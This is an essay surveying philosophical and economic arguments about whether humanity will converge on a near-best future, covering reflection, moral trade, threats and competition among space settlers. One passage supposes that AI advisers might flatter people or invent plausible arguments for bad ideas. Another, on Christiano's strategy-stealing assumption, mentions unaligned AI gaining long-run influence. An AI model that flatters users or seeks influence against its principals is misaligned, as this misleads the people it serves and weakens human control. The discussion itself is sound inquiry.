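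Many academic philosophers find something fetishistic in the *de dicto* motive, the desire to promote goodness as such, because it seems better to care about people. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply, in a footnote to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, that a mostly-great future may depend on this motive. If nearly all futures fall short, reaching a mostly-great one without aiming for it would be a coincidence.

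MacAskill and Moorhouse don't believe that nearly everyone with power will end up with the correct moral view and act on it, and most of their essay explains why. A surprising number of people who read their drafts did believe this. It is the most hopeful possibility, and politics would matter little if it were true, because even a dictator would work out what makes a future valuable and set about creating it.

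### Agreement that may not last

Humanity may seem to share its basic values already and to need only a better grasp of the facts. People who disagree about religion and politics mostly agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

Health and wealth help with nearly any goal, so people who want very different things can agree to pursue them. A hedonist and a preference theorist would both cure malaria. When there is nothing left to cure, the hedonist may want to redesign minds for uniform bliss, in which they would hardly want anything. The preference theorist might think this is worse than leaving minds as they were.

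People also agree because disagreement puts them at a disadvantage. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against polygamy, which had been a defining practice of the church. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. If some of today's agreement comes from needing to trade with neighbours and avoid fighting them, groups that could live comfortably in separate star systems might agree about much less.

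Much more reflection could move people's views further apart. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Forethought models reflection as a random walk on a plane. If each coordinate of a person's position has variance σ²t after time t, the gap between two independent walkers has variance 2σ²t in each coordinate. The typical gap is √2 times a walker's typical distance from the start and grows with √t, so in this model a hundred times as much reflection leaves people ten times as far apart.

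In the model, nothing pulls the walkers in the same direction. If good arguments pull everyone towards one view, and pull harder on those further from it, the gap eventually stops growing. So the model shows what divergence would look like but gives little reason to expect it. Past moral progress doesn't settle whether people would converge either, partly because we judge that progress by the values it produced.

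### What advisers could fix

Superhuman advisers should be very good at resolving some kinds of disagreement. They could predict what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia, and notice when someone's conclusions don't follow from their own principles. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, has speculated that human brains are so badly suited to philosophy that our greatest philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will eventually be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of years.

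Wise advisers help only if people want to know where their reflection leads and are prepared to act on it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Environmentalists and religious believers might ask an AI to reason within their commitments and never to question them. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger, but they would probably buy the present anyway.

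An adviser could try to persuade people, but a human may not be able to follow the arguments in a reasonable time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

People might instead defer to AI systems without understanding the arguments, as patients often do with doctors. Because of this possibility, *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, a forum post, puts the odds of a near-best future at about one in ten rather than lower.

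Deferring to AI systems works only if they are good at ethics. One commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at mathematics or coding, because developers train AI on huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has little of either. AI could even set philosophy back by inventing plausible arguments for bad ideas, or by assuring people that their own bad ideas are good. Another participant replied that science has to wait for experiments whereas philosophy needs only thought, and that AI systems have been fairly good at it so far. Alignment in this report's narrow sense wouldn't remove the first commenter's worry, because an aligned AI will flatter people who want flattery.

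People who want to follow their wiser selves still have to decide which ones to follow. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom Forethought cites on this point, imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to build intricate machines whose value it can't explain to him, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced this being. But some processes that amount to brainwashing would also make him agree with the self they produced, so he can't use his eventual agreement to decide which process to trust.

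If what is valuable for you is simply whatever you would value after ideal reflection, you can't test a method of reflection by checking whether it finds the truth. Picking the method your ideal self would pick is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system. Carlsmith thinks different methods may still agree on a lot, especially on what to avoid. That agreement would offer some protection against terrible futures, but it would help less with hitting a narrow target, where small differences in method could matter enormously.

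Some people hope for a long reflection, a period in which humanity could build extremely powerful AI but holds off until it has thought its values through. The delay would also give dangerous political movements time to take over. Something like China's Cultural Revolution could break out during this period, and its leaders could then build the AI to serve their cause. Such movements have tended to lose force over time, but new technology might change that.

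### Would there be anything to converge on?

Moral realists think that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes or wants. Anti-realists deny this. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that widespread convergence on the best future is unlikely whichever view is correct, though they think it is more likely if realism is true.

If moral realism is true, advisers might discover the moral truth and convince people who started out with very different values. But a truth that doesn't depend on what humans want might be alien to them and require things they have no wish to do. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs are motivating in themselves. If they are, people can avoid unwelcome motives by not finding out what is right, as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. If they aren't, everyone could learn what is right without changing how they act, as some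 people already do when they accept that they should give more to charity but don't give more.

These comparisons involve a real sacrifice, which weakens them. When people decide what to do with galaxies they will never visit, they may be able to do the right thing without giving up anything they would notice. A weak moral motive could then be enough, depending on what else they want the galaxies for.

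Under anti-realism, what morality requires is closer to what people want, but people have less reason to agree with each other. In the simplest version, one outcome is better than another from your perspective if you prefer it. You and I each want to avoid starving much more than we want people in general to avoid it, so society can't converge on both our preferences. A more sophisticated anti-realist looks at what people would prefer after reflection. But reflection leaves many choices open, including how much weight to give intuitions relative to simple principles, and how far to move from your initial views.

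Two people who reflect and both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are best. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that quenching a thirst, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that your child is happy have no distinctive feeling in common. New kinds of mind could also have countless experiences that no human has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if nothing about the experiences themselves determines which are best, two people are about as likely to choose the same one as to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

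Some readers objected that, even after reflection, they would still want other people to get what those people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that you and those people will have changed so much by then that you may be like a six-year-old who is sure of staying best friends with a classmate forever. This reply works well against someone who cares about others because they are similar, but less well against someone who wants people to live as they choose, whoever they turn out to be. That second person probably has an easygoing view, though, and so doesn't need everyone to converge. The anti-realist half of the argument therefore relies heavily on the earlier claim that the target is narrow.

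Many people expect humans to agree with one another after reflection but not with aliens or AI systems. Forethought makes a good case that this middle position is hard to defend. If the best future is a tiny target, shared human nature isn't precise enough to lead everyone to it. If something about good arguments or good experiences leads them there, it should also have some effect on aliens and AI systems.

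MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a calculation against seizing as much power as you can for your own values, which might seem sensible if nobody would converge with anyone. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power and, by your values, the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth with you in charge. Spending your life multiplying your power by a hundred would raise the future's value to about a millionth. Now suppose that broad convergence is possible and a future in which we survive is worth 0.1. Raising the chance of survival by one in a hundred thousand adds 0.1 × 0.00001, which is also a millionth, and they think a dedicated person can do better than that. They admit that the calculation won't persuade someone who is already extremely powerful.

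### Does abundance make people generous?

People have both selfish and altruistic wants, and the selfish ones seem easier to satisfy. A second house adds less to your life than the first did, but the second child you save matters as much as the first. A simple utility function captures this:

U(x, y) = f(x) + y,

where x is spending on yourself, y is spending on others, and f levels off. Take f(x) = 2,000√x, with both amounts in dollars. An extra dollar on yourself is then worth more than an extra dollar on others until you have spent $1 million. Someone with $1 million keeps all of it, and someone with $1 billion gives away 99.9%. Even if you halve the person's concern for others, the billionaire keeps only $4 million. People after the arrival of advanced AI could be millions of times richer than we are, so a very weak wish to do good might direct nearly all their resources.

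The argument fails if some selfish wants don't level off. You might think that 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good for you as 1,000, or you might want as many blissful copies of yourself as possible, a collection of galaxies, or a bigger galactic art installation than your rival's. If you value one of these even 1% more per dollar than helping others, and neither want ever levels off, all your spare money goes to the selfish one. Ideological wants can also keep growing without levelling off, and they may be completely misguided. So as people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on whichever wants level off most slowly, and those aren't necessarily altruistic.

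The very rich are the closest thing we have to a test. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A real return of 5% would give them $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, and they give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that return. The figure for giving is a rough one based on an estimate that people with more than $30 million gave $190 billion in 2022, and on the assumption that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, gave in proportion.

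The 6% figure may understate billionaires' generosity, because they reinvest most of their income. Forethought guesses that philanthropy makes up perhaps 20–50% of what they spend, and some of the reinvested money may also go to charity later. Even so, these figures are lower than the simple model above predicts, since it implies that someone that rich would give almost everything away. But billionaires are a few thousand people who are unusually good at making money, so they aren't representative of people in a future where everyone is rich.

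A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), suggested that wealth could also help because people who are better off, and whose childhoods were less harsh, have more time and energy to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that other leisure activities and social competition can still draw the ultra-wealthy away from thinking about ethics.

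### Could people get there without trying?

Selfish people with good advice might create an excellent future without aiming for one, if what is good for each person adds up to what is good overall. Wings likewise evolved several times although no animal was trying to evolve them, and humanity has become enormously richer over the past few centuries mostly because people wanted more for themselves and their families.

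Self-interested people with wise advisers would probably create a much better world than today's. But self-interest gives them no reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and it may give them a reason to create unhappy servants that do. The best experiences might also be so alien that people couldn't have them and remain themselves, so self-interest wouldn't lead people to seek them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the future could contain a lot of knowledge and other valuable things even if people wanted them only as means to something else. It would still contain less of them than if people had wanted them for their own sake, just as someone who buys books to be well read ends up with fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

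*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, a forum post, argues more modestly that people are mostly lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering when it saves them effort. The most efficient solutions don't seem to require suffering, and technology keeps making suffering easier to prevent, so there should be less of it in future. If efficient technology doesn't involve minds that suffer, this is a reason to doubt that the future will be bad on balance. But lazy people won't go to much trouble to create the best feasible future, so the argument doesn't support expecting anything close to it.

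### Moral trade

Even if only a small minority, perhaps one person in a thousand, ends up with the right values and the will to act on them, they might still get most of what they want by trading. A collector who loves Roman coins that show Julius Caesar can acquire most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. People can trade for moral reasons too. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world has improved.

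Forethought applies this to space. In its example, most people would be nearly satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians wants as much flourishing as possible. If the minority starts with a claim to 1% of every galaxy, it can offer its share of the Milky Way in exchange for the majority's share of all the others. The majority then has the whole Milky Way for its utopia and the utilitarians have the rest of the roughly 20 billion galaxies, so both groups get almost everything they wanted.

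Groups can also trade if one cares about nearby resources and another doesn't mind distance, or if they differ in patience or caution. Sometimes the same resources can serve both groups. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. AI could make these deals much easier by negotiating for everyone and enforcing contracts that nobody can break.

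The prospects are much worse when both sides want every galaxy and have exact, incompatible plans for them. Annie and Bob may agree that worship matters most but worship different gods, and then neither has much to offer the other. Both would find it easier to trade with Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. If two groups have one galaxy each, even a perfect compromise would give each at most the equivalent of two. A hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal on a hundred moral views at once.

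This problem could be common, because people whose wants are easy to satisfy will sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply, leaving the galaxies to people who want as much as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in a thousand is altruistic in the right way, so is about one in a hundred of those who want as much as possible. Unless people in this group can find good trades with one another, the altruists end up with around 1% of the resources, and on a linear view the future is worth about 0.01.

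### Paying for what everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is more hopeful about people with open-ended wants. People with incompatible main goals may still share a weaker wish, such as a wish for many flourishing civilisations. Suppose a million people have a galaxy each, and each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as flourishing strangers and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Without an agreement, each fills their galaxy with copies of themselves. If they all agree to create flourishing strangers instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

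The same researchers work through a case with $100 trillion to spend, in which a person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g,

where x is what the person spends on ordinary comforts, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
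| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar buys 0.025 units of utility if it goes to copies and almost none if it goes to the shared good. But if all 10 billion people contribute a dollar, each of them gets 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 units, twice as much as from copies. With fewer than 5 billion people, the agreement wouldn't be worth making.

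Everyone would like the others to pay for the shared good while they go on making copies. Governments deal with this problem today by taxing people. Forethought is less sure that voluntary contracts could deal with it, even with superintelligent help, because people could, for example, avoid paying by altering their own minds to stop valuing the shared good. The result also depends on the form of the utility function. Someone who always spends a fixed share of their income on moral causes, as many people seem to now, wouldn't raise that share just because each dollar achieved more.

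If the argument works, how good the future is depends less on how selfish people are and more on which weak preferences they share. The future could still fall far short of the best, because those shared preferences might be for something worthless, or for a kind of happiness much worse than the best kind.

### Concentrated power and bad timing

Bargaining works best when many people have something to bargain with. Suppose 1% of people have the right values and, with power spread evenly, trade lets them achieve 60% of the possible value. If one person chosen at random ruled everything instead, there would be a 1% chance of achieving all of it. Assuming any other ruler would produce nothing of value, the expected value would be 1% of what is possible. A real dictator would probably be worse than a random choice, because people who seek absolute power tend to have worse values than average.

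A majority could also ban what a minority values most, even if the ban did the majority little good. Waiting for everyone to finish reflecting before they bargain could also be a mistake. At the moment, most people would still get a lot out of ordinary comforts, and nobody knows what they will want after long reflection, so this is a good time to agree on a fair procedure. Once people are very rich and know exactly what they want done with each galaxy, they may have much less reason to compromise.

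### Threats

If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat a vast number of them unless he hands over some of his resources. If he gives in, the resources go to something he may think is worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. Unbreakable contracts are useful for trade, but they would also make threats like this more credible.

Let t be the share of resources that goes to carrying out the worst possible threats, and let each unit of bad count w times as much as a unit of good. If people use everything else perfectly, the value of the future is

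V = (1 − t) − w × t.

If threats use 1% of resources (t = 1%) and bads count as much as goods (w = 1), V is 0.98, so the threats hardly matter. If bads count 100 times as much (w = 100), V is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. For the future to be mostly great with w = 100, threats could use at most about 0.5% of resources. If threats used 1% of resources and the other 99% produced only a tenth of their potential value, bads would need to count only about ten times as much as goods to cancel out the goods.

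A weight of 100 isn't absurd. Some people think that extreme suffering matters far more than happiness, and terrible things may also take far fewer resources to create than wonderful ones. The value of t is harder to guess. People don't have to carry out threats that work, and victims might commit in advance to never giving in. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't looked into the issue closely and that there is little public writing about it, partly because discussing threats could make them more likely. They doubt that laws could easily solve the problem. Courts already punish blackmail, but it is hard to define which threats a legal system should forbid.

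They reach different conclusions about trade for different types of moral view. They assume that at least a small minority has the right values and can bargain.

| Moral view | Mostly-great future if some groups carry out threats? | And if nobody does? |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on value, goods and bads counted jointly, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
| Ceiling, counted jointly, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Likely |
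| Ceiling, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No ceiling, bads not much weightier | Unlikely unless other groups want compatible things | The same |
| No ceiling, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Unlikely unless other groups want compatible things |

On most of these views, preventing threats is worth a great deal, even if it is expensive.

### What each side has to assume

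Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) is one of the clearest statements of the hopeful side. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects patient people to gain influence over time, so that the outcome depends on what people want for the distant future. He finds this encouraging because people seem more high-minded when they think about the far future, and most would rather reflect further than fix their present values in place. He also thinks few people want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. He sees caring only about one's own nation as a modest distortion of caring about everyone, since even someone with that view wants people to flourish.

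He guesses that a world shaped by a bargain among everyone's long-term interests would be worse than one shaped by his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". If his values were correct, such a world would be worth about a tenth of the best one, which is close to MacAskill's estimate of 5–10% and far short of a mostly great future. The optimist and the pessimists therefore give similar estimates, and disagree more about whether a tenth is good news.

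Christiano's evidence is his impression of other people's values, which he says comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a reply hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent vast suffering, points out that religious fanatics and ethnic supremacists also care about the distant future. In the comments on his post, Christiano accepted that values could worsen while people were building machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that they would handle this, but put the chance below 90%.

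There may also be an easier route to good values than getting everyone to reflect. A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary suggested that most people follow the ethics of polite society, and that a few who seek the truth can gradually shift what polite society expects. Moorhouse replied that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive, and that bad ones might spread more easily. The commenter answered that even if true ideas spread no better than false ones, a few people pushing towards the truth should still have some effect.

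In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse lists several positions that would justify optimism. You could trust whatever processes guide the future to find what is truly valuable. You could expect them to approximate your own ideal reflection. You could want only that your own corner of the universe goes well and the rest contains nothing repugnant. Or you could want things that other groups can easily provide, and expect to get them through trade. He thinks these positions are harder to defend than they look, but not hopeless. Since any one of them would be enough for optimism, pessimists have to reject them all. They need the best futures to be a narrow target, people to remain divided or unmoved after reflection, and trade to leave most of the gap between the future we get and the best one. The pessimistic case depends heavily on the target being narrow, and the arguments for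 that rest on disputed ethical claims.

Another participant in the discussion thread with Moorhouse asked why anyone should aim for an ideal future they will probably miss, when they could improve society and move to a better position instead. Moorhouse agreed that giving one ruler total power in the hope that they choose well would be a bad idea, even if this gave the best chance of a great future. He hopes that aiming high and making steady improvements will mostly involve the same actions, such as preventing the concentration of power. The participant replied that the two approaches can conflict, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best future.

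## Models of competition: would good values lose to faster-growing ones?

Reflection and bargaining can shape the future only if the people who do them still have power when the large decisions are made. Some pessimists doubt they will, because they expect groups that put everything into growth to crowd out groups that spend some of their resources on living well. This could happen even if everyone starts with decent values and has AI that does what they ask.

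In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, meaning one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. A society that sets up markets or elections for its own purposes has chosen them, so they don't make its future evolutionary. Neither does a compromise that leaves everyone slightly dissatisfied. An evolutionary future could still be good, because the term describes only how the future comes about.

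Assadi's main example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so farming societies had more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers usually won, and over thousands of years the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi thinks it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Most people alive today probably wouldn't undo it, since cities, science and medicine came later. The example is good evidence that competition can make huge changes without anyone's consent, but much weaker evidence that the changes are bad in the long run.

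Many modern practices seem to survive without helping anyone compete. Countries often restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably help their economies. Constitutions and religions last for centuries for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Assadi suspects this freedom is temporary. We live far above subsistence, and technology changes so quickly that practices suited to one level have little time to spread before the next arrives. If growth and invention eventually slow, selection could eliminate practices that don't help their adopters compete.

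### A one-point difference in growth

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows at 10% a year. The other spends a little on art, leisure and looking after the weak, and grows at 9%. After t years, the slower group's share of their total wealth is

share = 1 / (1 + (1.10/1.09)ᵗ).

| Years | Slower group's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 250 | 9% |
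| 500 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |

Nobody has robbed or attacked the slower group, and after 500 years it is about 5 × 10¹⁸ times as rich as it was at the start. But on a linear moral view, it matters a great deal that the other 99% of the wealth belongs to people who will only ever spend it on more growth.

The example assumes that the difference in growth lasts for centuries, that both groups have room to expand, and that they never agree to slow down. Room is a serious problem at these growth rates. Nothing that leaves Earth today can get more than 500 light years away in 500 years, and a sphere of that radius contains perhaps two million stars, which seems too few for anyone to multiply their wealth by 5 × 10¹⁸. If growth at these rates stopped after a century, the slower group would still have 29%.

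### The race to settle space

Space offers the most room to expand, so competition there could last the longest. The economist Robin Hanson modelled this competition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), partly to explain why we see no sign of aliens. In his model, settlers send out "seeds" that land at oases, such as stars, build colonies there and launch more seeds. Settlers want different things, each colony acts as it likes, and an unclaimed oasis goes to whoever lands first.

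At the frontier, where nearly every oasis is still free, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

G = R / (C × A).

R is the wealth a colony has built up when it launches, after paying for its launch equipment. C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose G, the number of new colonies each colony founds, is 2. Some colonies could then launch sooner, while they were still poorer, or build faster seeds. They would each found fewer colonies, but as long as G stayed above 1, their descendants would multiply and move ahead of everyone else. Their descendants could do the same, and this would stop only when G had fallen to 1 and settlers had turned their whole surplus into speed. If a colony then launched a million seeds, on average one would found a new colony. A colony that used part of its wealth for anything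 else would fall behind and find the oases ahead of it taken.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. People often overlook the second part of this comparison. Settlers in a hurry have no use for resources that yield their benefits slowly, so they might leave behind most starlight and most of the mass of the stars. A slower wave of settlers could use what remained. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin, travelling at 79% of the speed of the first, would reach about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). He says he hasn't analysed such waves carefully, but they make the model less bleak than the paper's title suggests.

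The model also depends on selection acting over many generations. If settlers hop ten light years at a time, they need a billion hops to travel ten billion light years. Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme instead sends probes straight from our solar system to other galaxies. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that such long-range settlement involves few generations, so selection has much less time to change what settlers want. Competition inside the civilisation that launches the probes could still affect its strategy.

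Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. Play, humour and love may have helped our ancestors survive, but they might only waste time in an economy of digital minds that copy and edit themselves. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, digital minds hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised software until nothing conscious is left. In another, they stay conscious but do nothing except work. Assadi adds that selection for good workers could produce minds that enjoy their jobs more, or minds that are more afraid of doing them badly. The two kinds might be equally productive, in which case an employer who cared only about output would have no reason to prefer the happy ones.

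### Locusts

In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith separated several problems that people often treat as one. He uses "goodness" to mean things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He doesn't define it precisely, and asks only that we accept that being good is different from being powerful.

Carlsmith thinks that human workers can't compete in the long run, because AI will eventually do almost every job more efficiently. But human values could still win. A parent can protect their child by hiring a security guard who is much better at guarding than they are. The guard does the work, but the parent's values direct it. AI could likewise do all the work in an economy directed by people's values. Carlsmith calls this picture weird and doubts how neatly values can be separated from the work done on their behalf. Still, he thinks it is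 coherent enough to show that people could stop being useful as workers without their values losing the competition.

It may also be harder to train AI to pursue what is good than to pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. Solving alignment would remove this handicap, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with the handicaps that would remain.

He is fairly optimistic about races that leave every competitor worse off. Two countries may build huge arsenals because each fears the other, though both would rather spend the money on something else. Space settlers may waste the resources of whole galaxies on expanding faster, when all of them would prefer to go slower. These races are hard to stop, but every side would gain from stopping, and better technology should make it easier to reach agreements and keep them.

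Agreement doesn't help against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a galaxy gets you to the next one 1% sooner. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people and one that wants to fill it with paperclips would both hate to do this, so they could agree not to. A locust has no reason to join them, because it wants to burn galaxies. It would also welcome an arms race, because it likes building weapons. Carlsmith later regretted the word "locust" because it makes these agents sound like mindless pests. They would probably be extremely intelligent, since they would have to design spaceships and outwit rivals.

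Good values might have other handicaps. People with moral scruples may refuse to lie or steal when their rivals don't. The most competitive strategy might require tyranny or suffering, which would count against it for a good group but perhaps not for a bad one. Good groups may have to protect fragile human bodies. They may also use more resources to make sure their successors share their values. Groups that don't care what their successors want can use those resources elsewhere. Bad values might be more persuasive, and people who don't stop to think might move faster.

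Carlsmith thinks that dealing with rivals that won't bargain would require stopping them from arising or keeping them from becoming powerful. That could mean banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, or limiting reproduction, space settlement and military power. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. A government that could enforce such limits everywhere could also become totalitarian, incompetent or stagnant, and could end the experimentation through which people discover better ways to live. Even so, he concludes that the best futures would probably require much control over competition, at least when it involves locusts.

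This conclusion is less firm than it may sound, as Carlsmith partly admits. The claim that good values have no disadvantage against any possible rival is extremely strong, and he refuted it by choosing as the rival a pure locust, which real competition may never produce. There may also be no single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. But the problem can arise without pure locusts. If the groups that care slightly more about power for its own sake tend to win, the population can keep moving in that direction.

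### Copying the fastest strategy

A group with good values could copy the fastest-growing group's strategy and spend its wealth later. In the example with two groups, it would reinvest everything for 500 years, keep its half of the wealth, and then spend it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano names the general idea after a proof in game theory. In some games, an extra move can never hurt a player. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy, and both players can't win.

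In Christiano's version, if an unaligned AI can use some strategy to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous one to get a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources and power they can use for whatever they turn out to want. The same reasoning applies when all the AI is aligned and the rivals are people with worse values. But the claim is about power, and someone could keep their full share of it and still use it badly.

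Carl Shulman, who made the earliest version of this argument that Assadi knows of, applied it to space in 2012. He imagined a civilisation that wants to create happy lives racing against one that wants only to expand. The first can expand at nearly full speed until it has reached the furthest galaxies it can, then start creating happy lives. A probe would need to store an enormous amount of information anyway, and an instruction to create happy lives later might add a billionth to that. Since the rest of the probe weighs far more than its data storage, this might slow it down by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind, which is much less than the random variation between journeys.

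Shulman's argument relies on the limit to how far anyone can travel. In an endless universe, a speed advantage of even one part in a trillion would eventually let the faster civilisation surround the slower one and take nearly everything. In ours, colonisation ends before such a small difference can matter. Burning resources for extra speed also gains less as empty galaxies run out, so the patient civilisation can stop doing it well before the end. Hanson agreed that this could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that self-control is easier to program into a probe than to find in a person.

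Patience may even give altruists an advantage. In the two-group example, the group with good values grew more slowly, but the same arithmetic applies if the slower group spends its money on luxuries. Selfish people usually want to enjoy their wealth within their lifetimes, while altruists who care equally about people in every century have no reason to hurry. If both earn the same return, the altruists save more and own a growing share of total wealth. This is one reason why Christiano, in his 2013 essay, expected patient people to gain influence.

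Selection for patience isn't selection for kindness, however. Hanson found that selection would leave settlers with infinite patience for investments whose returns kept up with the moving frontier. Locusts would be just as patient as altruists, since they never want to stop investing. Patient altruists could therefore far outgrow selfish spenders and still only tie with locusts.

Waiting could also change a group's values. A group that spends centuries pursuing growth as a means to something else may come to want it for its own sake, and members who already feel that way may gain power. When the time came to spend its resources, the group might no longer want to. AI could help prevent this. Assadi points out that digital systems don't age or die, can check their copies for errors, and can go back to an earlier version if their goals drift. A group that wrote down its values carefully at the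 start might still have them at the end, but it would have fixed them before it knew much about what was worth wanting.

In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that humans may be unable to copy a strategy they can't understand. He argued that an aligned AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a simple goal as well as possible. Christiano replied that he had broad instructions in mind, such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", and that the AI could work out how. But he worried that people would hand their resources to an AI that only seemed like a good choice at the time, or would not care about the distant future at all. People who did either would lose influence even if good values had no built-in disadvantage.

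### If defence beats attack

A group would not need to copy the locusts for ten billion years if it could hold on to what it had. Whether it could depends on whether a star system is easier to defend than to conquer. Star systems are far apart, so sending an army between them takes a long time and a lot of energy. The first group to reach a system might be able to devote a small share of its resources to defence and make an attack take more resources than it was worth.

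One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose perhaps 20% of the expected value of the future. The second figure follows from the first if locusts take nearly everything when attack has the advantage and very little when it doesn't. Losing a fifth of the value would be a disaster, but it is much less than the nine tenths or more that MacAskill expects us to lose. On these numbers, people who win the competition and then want the wrong things are a bigger problem than locusts.

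The 80% is a personal judgement, and the same commenter gave reasons to doubt it. The structures that make the best use of a star's energy may be large and unable to dodge attacks, so a civilisation that wanted to be safe might have to use less efficient ones. Someone might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything the collapse reaches. The commenter thought there was about a 40% chance that this is possible in our universe. If it is, one small group could ruin the future for everybody, however well each star system defended itself.

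A strong advantage for defence would also make it much more important who arrives first. It would protect a cautious civilisation from locusts, but also the first reckless group to grab a galaxy from anyone with better ideas about how to use it. People who wanted to think carefully before launching their probes could permanently lose galaxies to people who didn't, because the race would be short and early, with little time to reflect.

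### How bad would the winners be?

Competition has also produced much of what people value. Humans who could trust one another hunted, traded and fought better than those who couldn't, and we evolved love, loyalty and a sense of fairness partly because they made cooperation easier. Future intelligent agents will still have reasons to cooperate. If warmth and honesty help them cooperate, selection could preserve these traits even if no one tries to.

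Human cooperation has mostly extended to those who have something to offer or can fight back. Our treatment of farmed animals shows how little cooperation can do for the weak. Digital minds might also cooperate through contracts they can't break, without needing to like each other. So the history of human cooperation is a good reason to doubt that competition would eliminate everything valuable, but it gives little reason to expect that the powerless would be treated well.

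Carlsmith thinks a world of locusts might be less bleak than it sounds. Any intelligent agent that can reflect on itself may be conscious, in which case locusts would be too. They would keep learning, and they might form something like an ecosystem of many changing strategies instead of filling the universe with copies of one thing. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, since missiles and factories aren't especially beautiful, and he expects wars to continue. He suggests that people's opinions of a locust world might resemble their opinions of nature, which some find wonderful and others find full of suffering. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be "really, really bad", and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

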